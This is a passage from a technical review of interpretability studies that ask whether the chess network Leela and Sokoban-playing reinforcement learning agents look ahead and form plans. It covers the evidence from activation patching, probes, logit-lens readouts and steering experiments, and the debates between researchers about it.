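Jenner replied in the same thread that there is a continuous spectrum between the two. A network could learn the sacrifice only for these exact squares, or also for its mirror image with the king on a8. It could also learn that the h7 pawn can't really defend g6 in such positions, which would apply to captures on g6 by any piece. Each step makes the pattern more general, and Jenner saw no point at which it turns into an algorithm. He guessed that Leela is somewhere in the middle. p.b. answered that the objection doesn't need a sharp boundary, as long as some part of the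 spectrum is clearly pattern recognition and would still produce the published results.

### Winning chances in 1,895 composed problems

In September 2024, p.b. turned the argument into a test based on Leela's two outputs, a move and an estimate of the chances of winning. If the network plays the first move of a mating combination because it has found the mate, it should also rate the position as a near-certain win. If it plays the move because the move looks right, its estimate might stay low.

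The test used problems that people had composed to be hard to guess, so they differ from positions in ordinary games. Starting from 193,704 problems on the website of the German chess composition association Schwalbe, p.b. removed those with invented rules and checked the solutions with Stockfish, which left 54,424. In many of these, White is winning anyway and the difficulty is finding the fastest mate, which Leela's training doesn't require. The final set therefore contained only the 1,895 problems with exactly one winning move, of which 1,274 were mates in fewer than ten moves.

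Leela found the first move in slightly more than half of these problems, and it solved deeper mates more often than shallower ones. Its estimated chance of winning was around 40% in the mates it solved, regardless of depth, and around 30% in those it missed. Once an engine has calculated a mate, its evaluation does not depend on the piece count, but Leela's estimate did. When White was far enough behind in pieces, the average estimate fell to zero, even in problems where Leela had picked the winning move.

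The result on depth is the weaker part of this evidence. As p.b. notes, a composer with only two or three moves to work with probably makes the first one more surprising, so short problems may be harder for reasons unrelated to calculation. On mate puzzles from Lichess, the trend runs the other way. Lin and colleagues tested BT4, a newer Leela network, without search, and its accuracy fell steadily with depth:

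| Mate in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.6% | 97.0% | 89.0% | 77.6% | 70.7% |

A network that calculates would show this decline, but so would one that stores patterns, because long combinations come up less often in training. If solving a longer puzzle means getting more moves right, some of the decline may also come from the extra chances to make a mistake.

Another possible sign of calculation would be that longer mates need more layers. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) examined a related question in Maia-3, a network that imitates human players of a chosen strength. At higher strength settings, the computation behind a move shifted towards deeper layers. The extra shift for puzzle solutions was about the same for mates in one, two and three moves. This is only indirect evidence about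 Leela, because Maia-3 is a different network and the study measured how computation changes with playing strength, not how many layers a mate requires.

The low winning chances are harder to explain away, but the argument from them assumes that Leela's move and value outputs draw on the same knowledge. Sandmann and colleagues found many positions where the two disagree. They studied puzzles in which the winning move ranks first in a middle layer but Leela plays a different move. In 97.0% of these, Leela's own value estimate is higher for the position after the winning move than for the position after the move it plays. These estimates came from separate runs on the later positions, so they show that Leela's move choices and evaluations can disagree, but not what Leela had computed from the original position.

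### What Jenner and p.b. still disagree about

Jenner replied that the composed problems may be too hard. He suggested that in many of them Leela doesn't understand the position and gets the first move right partly by luck, because the move looks natural even to a player who can't see why it wins. Leela can't be guessing at random, since it was right more than half the time and a typical position has about 30 legal moves. But an informed guess would explain why Leela's estimated winning chances stay low. His own team had tried to keep such guesses out of its puzzles by choosing ones that the weaker network failed to solve.

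The same filter had occurred to p.b., who expected critics to object that it selected problems because networks are bad at them. Jenner offered to test his explanation if p.b. shared the problems. If his explanation is right, then among problems the weak network fails, Leela's winning chances should be clearly higher when it finds the move than when it doesn't.

By the end of the exchange, Jenner and p.b. held fairly similar views. Jenner thought it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength and that most of its parameters store knowledge and patterns. In p.b.'s view, the results were compatible with look-ahead occasionally helping, but ruled out deliberate calculation as the explanation for a substantial part of Leela's success at puzzles. Jenner considered "ruled out" too strong for a test on one unusual kind of problem.

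Jenner and p.b. also disagreed about whether training has a turning point between stored knowledge and search. A network that learns a real search procedure no longer needs much of its stored knowledge, so p.b. expects training to remove that knowledge at some stage, as happens in some small networks trained on toy tasks. In p.b.'s view, this hasn't happened in Leela. Jenner describes a range from a pure look-up table to a brute-force search with no heuristics, places Leela far from both ends, and sees no special point between them.

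One proposed test was to retrain Leela briefly on helpmates, problems in which both sides cooperate to get one king mated. A general look-ahead procedure should adapt quickly, while patterns learned from competitive play would help little. Jenner expected Leela to learn helpmates faster than a new network would, but mostly for reasons closer to pattern recognition, so faster learning wouldn't have settled the argument.

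### What each account predicts for unfamiliar positions

The accounts differ most clearly on combinations missing from the training data. Suppose a network has never seen a piece on h6 block the rook's check, but has learned from other positions that a bishop on d2 can reach h6. According to p.b., a network that matches patterns would play the sacrifice, because it has not learned to connect the bishop's move with this motif. A network that steps through the line would reach the position after the rook move, find the block and reject the sacrifice.

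Many unfamiliar positions would not separate the accounts, however:

| Position | If the network steps through lines | If it matches patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar mate with a defence missing from training | Rejects the sacrifice | Plays the sacrifice |
| Long forced line unlike any in training | Finds it, if its layers suffice | Usually misses it |
| Familiar tactic with an unfamiliar piece elsewhere | Finds it | Finds it |
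| New rule for winning the game | Fails if it still evaluates by the old rule | Fails |

The largest test on unfamiliar positions mostly covers the last two rows. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, 2025) trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's best move. They first removed from the training data every position with more pieces of one type than a player starts with, such as three white queens, or with two bishops on squares of the same colour. Counting a puzzle as solved only if the whole sequence of moves was correct, the network solved 58.8% of 1,000 ordinary puzzles and 54.7% of 1,000 puzzles with the excluded features.

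That is a small loss, but a third queen in the corner leaves most tactical patterns intact, so the result fits either account. The network had more trouble in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back rank. In a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it came third of six in standard chess and fifth in Chess960. Its Lichess ratings in the two games were almost the same, 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that Stockfish searches in the same way in both games, while people on Lichess also rely on familiar patterns and so get weaker too. This suggests that the network relies on patterns, though a program that looks ahead but judges the final positions by experience would also play worse in Chess960.

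The network came last in Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king and Black wins by capturing everything. Even a perfect search would fail in this variant if it evaluated positions by the standards of normal chess. Nobody has looked for future moves inside this network, so its results are weak evidence about the mechanisms in Leela.

### Fifth and seventh moves

If Leela had memorised each combination separately, its internal mechanisms would probably differ from motif to motif. Jenner's main evidence against memorisation was that the same attention heads matter in a wide range of positions. Cruz examined this more closely, in longer lines of play.

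Cruz sorts puzzles by the squares where the moves land, numbering the squares in the order they first appear. In the knight sacrifice, the knight and the pawn that captures it both land on g6 and the rook lands on h4, so the puzzle is type 112. A puzzle whose three moves land on three different squares is type 123. In a puzzle of type 11223, White gives up a piece on one square, moves to a second square where Black captures again, and finishes on a third.

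The fifth move's landing square mattered in most types of five-move puzzle. Patching it had a strong effect in type 11223, a moderate one in 11234 and hardly any in 11233. The effects of the third move in shorter puzzles follow the same order, with type 112 ahead of 123 and 123 ahead of 122. A move's influence seems to depend on where it lands relative to the two moves before it. It has the most influence when those two shared a different landing square, and the least when it lands where the opponent has just moved.

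The attention head L12H12 also fits this description. In type 11223 it carries information from the fifth move's square to the squares of the first and third moves, and in some seven-move types it has a small effect from the seventh move's square to the first's. It seems to respond to a relation between moves wherever that relation occurs in the line. There are exceptions, such as type 12334, where the head mostly carries information from the third move's square although Cruz's rule predicts the fifth's.

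Other types of puzzle depend on other heads. Patching L12H12's whole output in type 112 lowered the log odds of the correct move by 0.73 on average, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to about 33%. This was the largest effect of any head in the three-move puzzles. When all three moves landed on the same square, heads L11H10 and L11H13 mattered most, although cutting their individual connections had little effect. Head L13H3 also helps carry information back in some five-move types, but less than L12H12 does.

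The network's look-ahead appears to reach its limit at around seven moves. Cruz collected about 2,200 seven-move puzzles, using a looser filter because so few exist. Patching the seventh move's square had a small effect in most puzzle types. Probes became less accurate with each further move by the player, and for the seventh move they were only slightly better than probes on a random network. Probes also predicted the opponent's replies with high accuracy, although patching those squares had no significant direct effect. They were less accurate for the opponent's second reply (the fourth move) than for the player's own fifth move, which is odd if the network works through the line in order.

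These results are evidence against the network memorising one rule per combination, since some of the same components serve early and late moves. The network could still be recognising patterns built from reusable parts. A head that responds to "two moves on one square, then a move elsewhere" could equally be part of a search procedure or a general component of pattern recognition. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

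### Positions with two promising lines

A network can compare lines of play only if it represents more than one. Cruz looked for positions where Leela gives each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%, and where each move has a predictable continuation, with at least 70% on one reply and one follow-up. The first and third moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares, and neither line could be a quick checkmate. Of about four million Lichess puzzles, 609 qualified.

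Each altered board had to spoil the first moves of both lines, A and B, so that the swapped activations wouldn't favour one line from the outset. Cruz then patched one square at a time. Patching the landing square of B's first move made A's first move more likely, and vice versa. This is almost guaranteed, because Leela computes the score of B's first move partly from that square, and the probabilities of all moves must add up to 100%. If each first move has a probability of 45% and a patch halves B's share before the probabilities are rescaled, A's rises to about 58% even though its score hasn't changed.

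Patching the square where B's *third* move would land often made A's *first* move more likely, and vice versa. Leela therefore has information about the continuations of both lines in a single forward pass, and disrupting that information for one line counts against the line's first move. Attention head L12H12 carried information within each line but little between them.

The effects are smaller than in puzzles with one line, partly because Leela's probability is already divided. The samples are also small, with 36, 111, 49 and 71 examples in the four types of puzzle Cruz plots. The pattern is clearest in the types where L12H12 is also active.

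Jenner described a related test in his interview with Filan. His team set up a few positions with two different first moves that both start a winning attack, and measured Leela's evaluation. Disrupting one of the moves left the evaluation high, while disrupting both made it collapse. He compared this to a logical "or", or to taking a maximum. Search has exactly this structure, because a position is worth as much as its best line:

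$$V = \max(V_A, V_B)$$

If either line wins, the position is still winning without the other. The team never extended this analysis to a large set of puzzles, and a network that merely adds up evidence could also behave this way, because a winning probability can't rise above 100%. Suppose the log odds of winning start at −2 and each attacking pattern adds 4. With both patterns the probability is 99.8%, with one it is still 88%, and with neither it is 12%. To tell whether the network takes a maximum or a sum, an experiment would have to measure log odds and vary the strength of each line.

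### A pathway for each candidate move

Lin and colleagues studied the question without choosing squares in advance. They trained transcoders to imitate BT4's MLPs, and similar sparse modules called Lorsas to imitate its attention. Each module has 16,384 features, of which 30 are active on any one square. Three chess players rated these features as far more consistent than the network's own neurons. The imitation is imperfect, and in some middle layers the Lorsas capture only a little over 60% of the variation in the original attention output.

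For each candidate move, they build a pathway in two stages. They remove one active feature at a time and record the change in the move's probability:

$$\text{Eff}(f, m) = P(m \mid f \text{ removed}) - P(m)$$

The features with the largest effects become the nodes of a graph. The researchers then remove each node again and measure how much the activations of later nodes change. If a later node's activation changes by more than 10%, they draw an arrow to it from the removed node.

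For the knight sacrifice on g6, the pathway contains features for the rook's attack on h4, and an attention feature in the last layer carries this information back to g6. This matches what Jenner and colleagues had inferred from patching, although the method and the Leela network were different.

Lin and colleagues used three measures to compare the pathways of Leela's two most likely moves. *Overlap* is the number of features that the two pathways share, divided by the number that appear in either. *Cohesion* is how much removing a feature affects later features in the same pathway, on average, and *coupling* is how much it affects features in the other pathway, on average.

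The sets of the 100 most influential features for each move overlapped by 7.05% on average, or about 13 shared features, compared with 0.17% expected for random sets. The overlap rose to 13.7% when both moves started from the same square. It was 8.39% when Leela was undecided and 1.63% when it was confident. In the confident cases, cohesion was 67.1% and coupling was 1.8%, so features strongly affected others in their own pathway but had little effect on those in the other pathway.

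Lin and colleagues call this parallel reasoning, and the network clearly uses largely different features to prepare different moves. But some of this separation comes from the architecture, because the scores of different moves depend on different pairs of squares. And where Leela is confident by their definition, the second move has a probability of at most 10%, so its pathway belongs to a move to which the network gives little probability.

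### A mate in one at 28.8%

One position in the same study shows that this is far from an orderly search. White can mate at once by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 assigns this move 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it assigns to a pawn capture on g7 that also gives check. It assigns 26.1% to another queen capture.

The network represents both facts that make the mate work: White's bishop on d3 supports the queen on h7, and Black's rook doesn't defend that square. When Lin and colleagues strongly suppressed three features that carry the bishop's influence to h7, the probability of the mating move fell to 0.7%. When they made the network treat h7 as defended by the rook, it fell to 9.3%.

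White's own pawn on g2 makes the network less likely to choose the mating move, although the pawn has no bearing on the mate. With the pawn removed, the network gives the mating move 91.7%. Leaving the pawn in place and removing only the feature that detects it gives 90.6%. Lin and colleagues' explanation is that the pawn makes White's queen and king appear safe, which biases the network towards a more conservative move. Their interventions on the intermediate steps support this only weakly. Suppressing the feature that tracks whether the queen is protected raised the figure for the mating move by 3.6 percentage points, out of a total increase of about 62.

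A program that tried each legal move and checked whether Black could reply would find this mate immediately, and the pawn on g2 couldn't affect the result. BT4 evidently doesn't reliably run such a check and act on it. But the case is exceptional, since the network solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles. If the pawn capture also wins, Leela's choice between the two moves makes little difference to the outcome of the game.

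### Is weighing moves in parallel a form of search?

Search requires more than weighing moves in parallel, because the scores must also depend on where different lines lead. Every network of this kind scores all legal moves at once and favours the highest score, even if each score comes from a crude rule about the current position. Separate pathways can therefore exist without any look-ahead.

Cruz's two-line puzzles come closest to meeting that requirement. In some positions, Leela represents the continuations of two possible first moves, and each continuation affects which move it chooses. If search only means comparing several represented lines, this is modest evidence for a narrow form of it, with two lines of three moves each. There is still no good evidence that Leela does the kind of search p.b. had in mind, which is generating the lines by working out one position after another, or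 that it could do so for a combination unlike those in its training.

An experiment on the training data could test whether the network compares lines of play or recognises long patterns. In one version, p.b. proposed training a network both to choose moves and to recognise forced mates, but removing one tactical motif from the mate-recognition examples only. The network would still learn which moves to play. It should then recognise the omitted mates if it can follow those moves to the end, but not if it relies on stored patterns. Jenner pointed out that recognition of a narrow motif might carry over anyway, because both skills use the same layers. He was much less sure that this would happen with a broad motif, such as all back-rank mates.

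A better design would therefore train three networks, removing more positions from the training data each time. The first network's data would exclude bishops blocking a rook's mate on the h-file, the second's would exclude such blocks on any file, and the third's would exclude any piece blocking any mate. All three datasets would still include bishops making the same moves for other purposes. The experimenters would then add a bishop on d2 to the knight sacrifice position and test whether each network rejects the sacrifice, and whether patching h6 and h4 shows the same flow of information as in ordinary puzzles. Filtering on this scale is practical, since Mészáros and colleagues removed about 2.5 million of 528 million positions before training their network. If performance collapsed after the first deletion, Leela-like networks would be storing motifs, but if it survived the last, the network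 would have to be working out the defence from how the pieces move.

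## Can a network find the winning line and still choose another move?

Jenner and colleagues tested for look-ahead only in puzzles that Leela solves. In those puzzles, Leela always plays the move that the look-ahead supports, so the results can't show what happens when the look-ahead supports a move that Leela doesn't play.

In *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, first posted in August 2025, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek tracked Leela's preferred move from layer to layer. In some puzzles, the right move ranked first in an earlier layer, but Leela played a different one. A later revision, retitled *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, tested Leela for look-ahead on these puzzles and tried to explain why Leela doesn't play the right move.

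### Reading out a move after each layer

The logit lens shows what a network would output if its remaining layers added nothing. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it for language models in 2020. Because each layer of a standard transformer only adds to the residual stream, the lens can pass the vector from any layer straight to the network's output component.

Leela needs a modified version of the lens because it rescales the vector after every addition. A vector taken from a middle layer has not gone through the later rescalings, but the output component normally receives one that has. Sandmann and colleagues therefore set the outputs of all later attention and feed-forward blocks to zero but kept the rescaling steps. They avoided versions of the lens that train a decoder to reproduce the network's final output, because that training penalises the disagreements they wanted to study.

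They then held a tournament between the layers, in which each layer always played its top move. Leela's layers are numbered from 0, so layer 14 is the last.

| Move read out after | Input | Layer 0 | Layer 5 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Layer 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo rating | 351 | 609 | 993 | 1117 | 1356 | 1670 | 2268 |

Playing strength hardly improves between layers 5 and 11, then rises by about 1,150 rating points in the last three layers. The jump begins in the layer that contains L12H12, the attention head that carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. The middle layers may contain more chess knowledge than their ratings indicate, but in a form that the output component can't use.

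In single positions, progress is less orderly. One puzzle that Leela solves starts with a knight sacrifice on g3, which forces a pawn capture and allows a rook to mate on h6. After layer 6, the knight move leads with 27%. After layers 9 and 10, the top move is a queen check that loses the queen. After layer 12, it is the rook move to h6, with 52%, which is the mating move played too early. By the final layer, the knight move leads again with 88%.

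### Forgotten puzzles

In a forgotten puzzle, the correct first move ranks first after some earlier layer but not in Leela's final output. Sandmann and colleagues searched the Lichess puzzles for these, again keeping only puzzles that the weak network fails and in which the opponent's reply is nearly forced. They also required Leela to assign more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier moves had been played, so Leela can finish these combinations if the first move is played for it. They found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solves. Forgotten puzzles also appear in four other Leela networks of various sizes.

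In 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice. In 68.3%, Leela plays a quiet move instead.

In one of them, Black can force mate in two by capturing on f1 with the queen. These are the probabilities of that move, of another queen capture that loses badly, and of the retreat that Leela finally prefers:

| Move | Layer 0 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final output |
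|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes f1 (forces mate) | 45.7% | 60.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Queen takes h2 (loses) | 23.8% | 23.3% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| Queen retreats to c8 (loses) | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 37.0% |

Most cases are less dramatic. In another puzzle, a queen sacrifice that forces mate finishes at 35.99%, just behind a pawn move at 36.12%.

The table also shows a weakness in the definition, since a correct move may rank first early on by luck. The mating move already leads after layer 0, but calculation is very unlikely to explain this so early in the network. The runner-up there is another queen capture, and a crude preference for captures would explain both. The mating capture does not pull clearly ahead of the losing one until layer 12. The claim that Leela finds these solutions and then discards them therefore needs separate evidence that look-ahead contributed.

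### Look-ahead in puzzles that Leela gets wrong

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three main look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. They had to change how they chose the altered boards, because the correct move already has a low probability. They required the move's log odds to fall by at least 1.0, rather than its probability to fall below a fixed level.

Again, patching the third move's target square had an unusually large effect. Look-ahead counted as present in a puzzle if this effect exceeded the 95th percentile of the effects from patching a random square. By that standard, it was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles suitable for the test.

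The connection through L12H12 also works much as it does in solved puzzles. Zeroing the attention weight between the squares of the third and first moves lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of forgotten puzzles. In 61.6% of them, it had a larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together. In the missed mate in two, it reduced the probability of the queen capture from 5.8% to 1.0%.

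Probes for the third move reached 79% accuracy on forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% on solved ones. Some of this gap may be unrelated to Leela's look-ahead, since probes on a network with random weights also did worse on forgotten puzzles.

These results show that look-ahead supports the correct move, but not that it put the move in first place. To test that, the researchers took the 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move still ranked first after layer 13. They cut the L12H12 connection and read out the move again:

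| Attention weights set to zero | Correct move loses first place after layer 13 |
|---|---|
| The weight from the third move's square to the first's | 29.9% |
| The head's other 4,095 weights | 9.8% |
| Only the strongest of those other weights | 5.8% |

Cutting the corresponding weight in head L13H3 as well raised the figure to 44.4%. Sandmann and colleagues consider these figures lower bounds, because the information can also travel by other routes. The correct move was often only narrowly ahead, with a median probability of 39%, so small disturbances sometimes displaced it too. Look-ahead was therefore necessary for the intermediate solution in a substantial minority of the tested cases, and perhaps in most. But an early preference for forcing moves could still explain the intermediate solution in many of the 8,648 puzzles.

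The paper concludes that Leela computes the correct solution but does not use it. "Outweighed" would describe the evidence better than "not used", because cutting one connection reduces the mating move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. The look-ahead evidently still influences the output, but not enough to decide the move.

### Where the correct move loses

Sandmann and colleagues trace most of the override to the last layer's feed-forward block. Its output is much larger than that of any earlier feed-forward block, so it can change the move probabilities considerably.

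The last layer is only part of the explanation. In 56% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move had already lost first place by layer 13. In the missed mate, the queen capture still led after layer 13, but its probability had already fallen from 88% to 31%.

The last layer moves the correct move into first place more often than it removes it. In about 5,500 puzzles, or 23.3% of those the network solves, the correct move does not rank first until the final output. The last layer removes the correct move from first place in 3,781 puzzles. A network cut off after layer 13 would also be about 600 Elo points weaker.

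Leela was trained to match the results of a search, so its wrong moves might have been the ones that training rewarded. To check, the researchers ran the search used in training on every forgotten puzzle. On average, the search directed 93.1% of its visits to the correct move, and it ranked that move first in 99.4% of the puzzles. If these positions had come up in training, Leela would have been trained to play the correct move. More likely, the late layers favor the kinds of moves that usually work in ordinary games but fail in puzzles like these.

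### Steering against safe play

To find out what those preferences are, the researchers used Stockfish 8, an older version of the engine whose evaluation consists of terms that people can interpret, such as king safety and threats. For each legal move $m$, they calculated how much it changes a term $c$, then averaged these changes using the layer's own move probabilities $\pi_\ell$:

$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\Delta c_m$$

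Suppose a layer gives 75% probability to a move that improves king safety by 0.2 pawns and 25% to one that worsens it by 0.4. Its preference for king safety is the weighted average, (0.75 × 0.2) − (0.25 × 0.4) = 0.05 pawns. Across 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers favoured attacking moves. The late layers shifted towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

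To change these preferences, the researchers calculated, for each term and layer, the direction in the activations that most increases the final output's preference for that term. They then added a multiple of this direction to the vectors at all 64 squares. In the best setting, they added a vector at layer 13 that opposed the preference for reducing the opponent's threats and was half as long as the average activation vector.

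The researchers chose this setting on 10,000 general puzzles and then applied it unchanged to the forgotten ones. It recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, excluding 53 that also appeared in the general set.

### Do the preferences cause the override?

As a control, the researchers tuned the strength of 50 random vectors in the same way, and steering with the safety terms did substantially better. They also used half of the general puzzles to select the term, layer and strength together, and the other half for testing. Over 200 random splits, the selected term was always one of the four related to safety. The average solve rate was 92.3%, compared with 88.6% without steering.

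Another possible explanation is that the steering vector simply favours captures and checks, which begin nearly all of these solutions. Across 31 terms, those that more strongly distinguished such moves from others tended to steer better, with a correlation of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles. Three of the four safety terms still worked clearly better than this relationship predicts, but the player's own king safety did only slightly better. A preference for captures and checks therefore probably explains only part of the effect.

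Steering also affected puzzles outside the forgotten set. On the general puzzles, the best setting solved 519 that Leela had failed without steering and failed 129 that it had solved. It solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in that set, but also 34.4% of those in which no layer had ever ranked the solution first. These percentages imply that nearly half of the 519 gains came from the second group, where steering must do more than bring back a discarded move. It may simply make Leela play more aggressively, which helps in puzzles because they tend to reward sacrifices. The 129 losses may therefore understate the harm in ordinary games, where caution is more often right.

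The best evidence that steering weakens an override comes from applying it much earlier, at layer 2. This recovered 240 forgotten puzzles. In those puzzles, the correct move's probability stayed close to its usual course through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain in log odds appeared only in the final layer. If the steering had worked by helping Leela find better solutions, the gain should have appeared sooner.

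Together, the controls make it likely that preferences for safe play contribute to the override. They don't prove that these preferences are the main cause in every recovered puzzle, because a push towards attack could also compensate for some other fault. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't identified how the network implements the preferences. Stronger evidence would come from finding the responsible units in the last feed-forward block and showing that removing them restores the forgotten solutions without making Leela more aggressive elsewhere.

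### What Leela's evaluations add

Leela's value network rates the position after the correct move higher than the position after Leela's own choice in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles. In the missed mate, it gives Black a 99.8% chance of winning after the queen capture and a 98.9% chance of losing after the retreat. A program that ran Leela on both resulting positions and compared the evaluations would nearly always pick the correct move.

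This doesn't mean that Leela rates the puzzle position as winning when it chooses its move. Before the queen capture, its estimated chance of winning is only 1.4%. Across all forgotten puzzles, the estimate averages 21.6%, compared with 63.0% for solved ones. It is close to the average over the positions that Leela's own moves lead to, weighted by their probabilities:

$$V(s) \approx \sum_m \pi(m)\,V(s_m)$$

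Here $s_m$ is the position after move $m$. For forgotten puzzles, the weighted average gives a 23.0% chance of winning. The correct move receives only 16.9% of the probability on average, so it can't raise the estimate much. The network's wrong choice of move is consistent with its wrong evaluation of the position.

These low estimates resemble p.b.'s finding that Leela often picks the winning move in composed problems without rating the position as a win. p.b. suggests that the network's middle layers have recognised a promising sacrifice but haven't found the mate. However, Leela computes its evaluation from the last layer, so whatever suppresses the move may also lower the evaluation. Reading out the evaluation after layer 12, where the queen capture is at 88%, would help decide between these explanations.

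### From a represented plan to the chosen move

In the missed mate, Leela does not capture on f1, although someone who saw only the effect of cutting the L12H12 connection would reasonably predict that it does. Cutting the connection changes the capture's score but not which move ranks first. Finding a plan in a network, even one that affects the output, therefore does not show that the plan decides the action. To show that, an experimenter has to remove the plan and check whether the network chooses differently.

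A network that plays the wrong move may still have the information to find the right one. When Sandmann and colleagues restored Leela's tree search with a limit of eight positions, Leela played the correct move in 53.7% of the forgotten puzzles. With a limit of 2,048 positions, it did so in 99.1%.

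## Do agents trained on Sokoban form plans and act on them?

Leela starts each move with a fresh forward pass, so a plan has little time to develop. But agents trained on Sokoban carry an internal state from one move to the next. Researchers can read a plan from that state, follow it as it changes, and edit it to see whether the agent takes a different route.

### A game of irreversible pushes

A Sokoban level is a grid, here 8 squares by 8, with walls, four boxes and four targets. The player moves one square at a time and wins by getting every box onto a target. Walking into a box pushes it one square, unless a wall or another box is on the far side. The player can't pull boxes.

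A wrong push can make a level unsolvable long before the game ends. For example, a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out. A less obvious mistake is to push a box onto a target at the entrance to a corridor when another box and target are at the far end. The push earns an immediate reward but blocks the player from entering the corridor. In the experiments, an agent gets 1 point for each box it pushes onto a target, loses 1 for pushing a box off, gets 10 for finishing the level and receives a small penalty for every step.

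The agents learn by model-free reinforcement learning, which means that they have no separate component for predicting what the board will look like after a move. (MuZero, a well-known model-based system, learns such a component and runs a tree search on it.) The network outputs a probability for each action and an estimate $v$ of the reward still to come. After the agent has acted and collected a return $g$, training changes the weights in the direction

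$$(g - v)\,\nabla \log \pi(a)$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the probability that the network gave to the action $a$. If the network expected 5 points and got 8, the action becomes more likely, and if it got 2, less likely. Nothing in this rule mentions plans.

### More time, more solved levels

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, introduced the DRC agent. Its layers have the same layout as the board, and in the standard version each layer keeps 32 numbers, the cell state, for every square. To update a square, a layer combines the numbers at that square and its eight neighbours with an encoding of the current board and a summary of the layer's whole grid. There are three layers, and the agent runs the stack three times (three ticks) before each action:

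$$s_t = f(f(f(s_{t-1}, i_t), i_t), i_t)$$

Here $i_t$ is the encoded board, $f$ is one run through the stack, and $s_{t-1}$ is the state left over from the previous move. If a computation is unfinished when the agent has to move, it can continue during the next move.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, asking whether a definition should exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly. They proposed that a planner should cope with new situations, learn from few examples and make good use of extra time, and their agent did all three. It solved 99% of unseen levels of ordinary difficulty, while three networks with built-in planning structures solved 84%, 57% and 56%. When it had trained on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels, compared with 33.5 points for a smaller DRC agent.

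Researchers tested whether the agent benefits from extra computation by holding it still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The board doesn't change during these "thinking steps", so the agent gets no new information about it, but the network runs three more ticks per step. The agent then solved about 5% more levels of medium difficulty. A simpler recurrent network without the grid layout did not improve.

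The extra time might also help heuristics, because information in a DRC agent travels largely between neighbouring squares, so information about distant walls and boxes takes a while to arrive.

### A map of arrows

Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC agent, which solved 97.3% of unseen ordinary levels, and looked for a plan in its cell state. They guessed that a network laid out like the board would store its plan square by square, with the activations at each square representing what will happen there. They defined two concepts, each with five possible values: *up*, *down*, *left*, *right* and *never*.

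The agent approach direction of a square is the direction in which the agent will move the next time it steps onto that square. The box push direction is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square. Each has the value *never* if the event won't happen before the level ends.

Suppose a box stands three squares to the left of its target and the agent will push it straight there. The box push direction is *right* for the box's square and the next two, and *never* for the target. The agent approach direction is also *right* for those three squares if the agent next enters them while pushing. Once the box leaves its first square, that square's box push direction becomes *never*, unless another box will pass through later.

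These values depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could assign them only after watching a whole episode. A probe that reads them from the cell state is therefore predicting the agent's behaviour.

They also tested whether the agent instead stores a list of actions, such as "left in two steps, up in three". Probes that read an entire layer at once predicted these actions only slightly better than probes on the raw board. The plan seems to be a map of arrows, which can show how two boxes will travel without showing which one goes first.

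### Reading one square at a time

The simplest probe receives the 32 numbers that one layer holds for one square and predicts that square's arrow. Most squares have the value *never*, so a probe that always answered *never* would look accurate. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of predicted *lefts* that are right) with recall $R$ (the share of true *lefts* that the probe finds):

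$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

They computed it for each of the five values and took the average. Always answering *never* gives four scores of zero and an average below 0.2. For the best layer in each case, the averages are:

| Input to the probe | Agent approach direction | Box push direction |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's activations, one square | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Raw board, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
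| Agent's activations, 3 × 3 squares | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Raw board, 3 × 3 squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |

Widening the window improves the probes on the raw board far more than those on the activations, so the agent evidently stores most of the information about a square's future at that square.

The one-square baseline is easy to beat, however. A single square of the raw board shows only whether it holds a wall, a box, a target or the agent, while the activations at that square also include information from the surrounding squares. Some of the gap could come from this mixing, even if the agent forms no plan. Testing a copy of the agent with random weights, the control that Jenner and colleagues used for Leela, would show how much.

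### Fifteen extra ticks

When the researchers decoded all 64 squares together, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The agent's path contained more mistakes than the box routes, mostly where the agent walked without pushing a box, but the agent usually corrected these mistakes in later ticks.

In one level, the arrows after the first tick led a box down a short corridor to the nearest target. Pushing the box that way would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box. Over the following ticks, the arrows changed to a longer route that left the corridor open. In another level, two boxes had routes to the same target for the first three ticks. One box could reach only that target, and the other box's route then switched to a free target.

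Bush and colleagues interpret these revisions as evaluation, which their definition of planning requires. The examples come from hand-built levels that the team chose for display, so they show that such revisions can happen but not how often.

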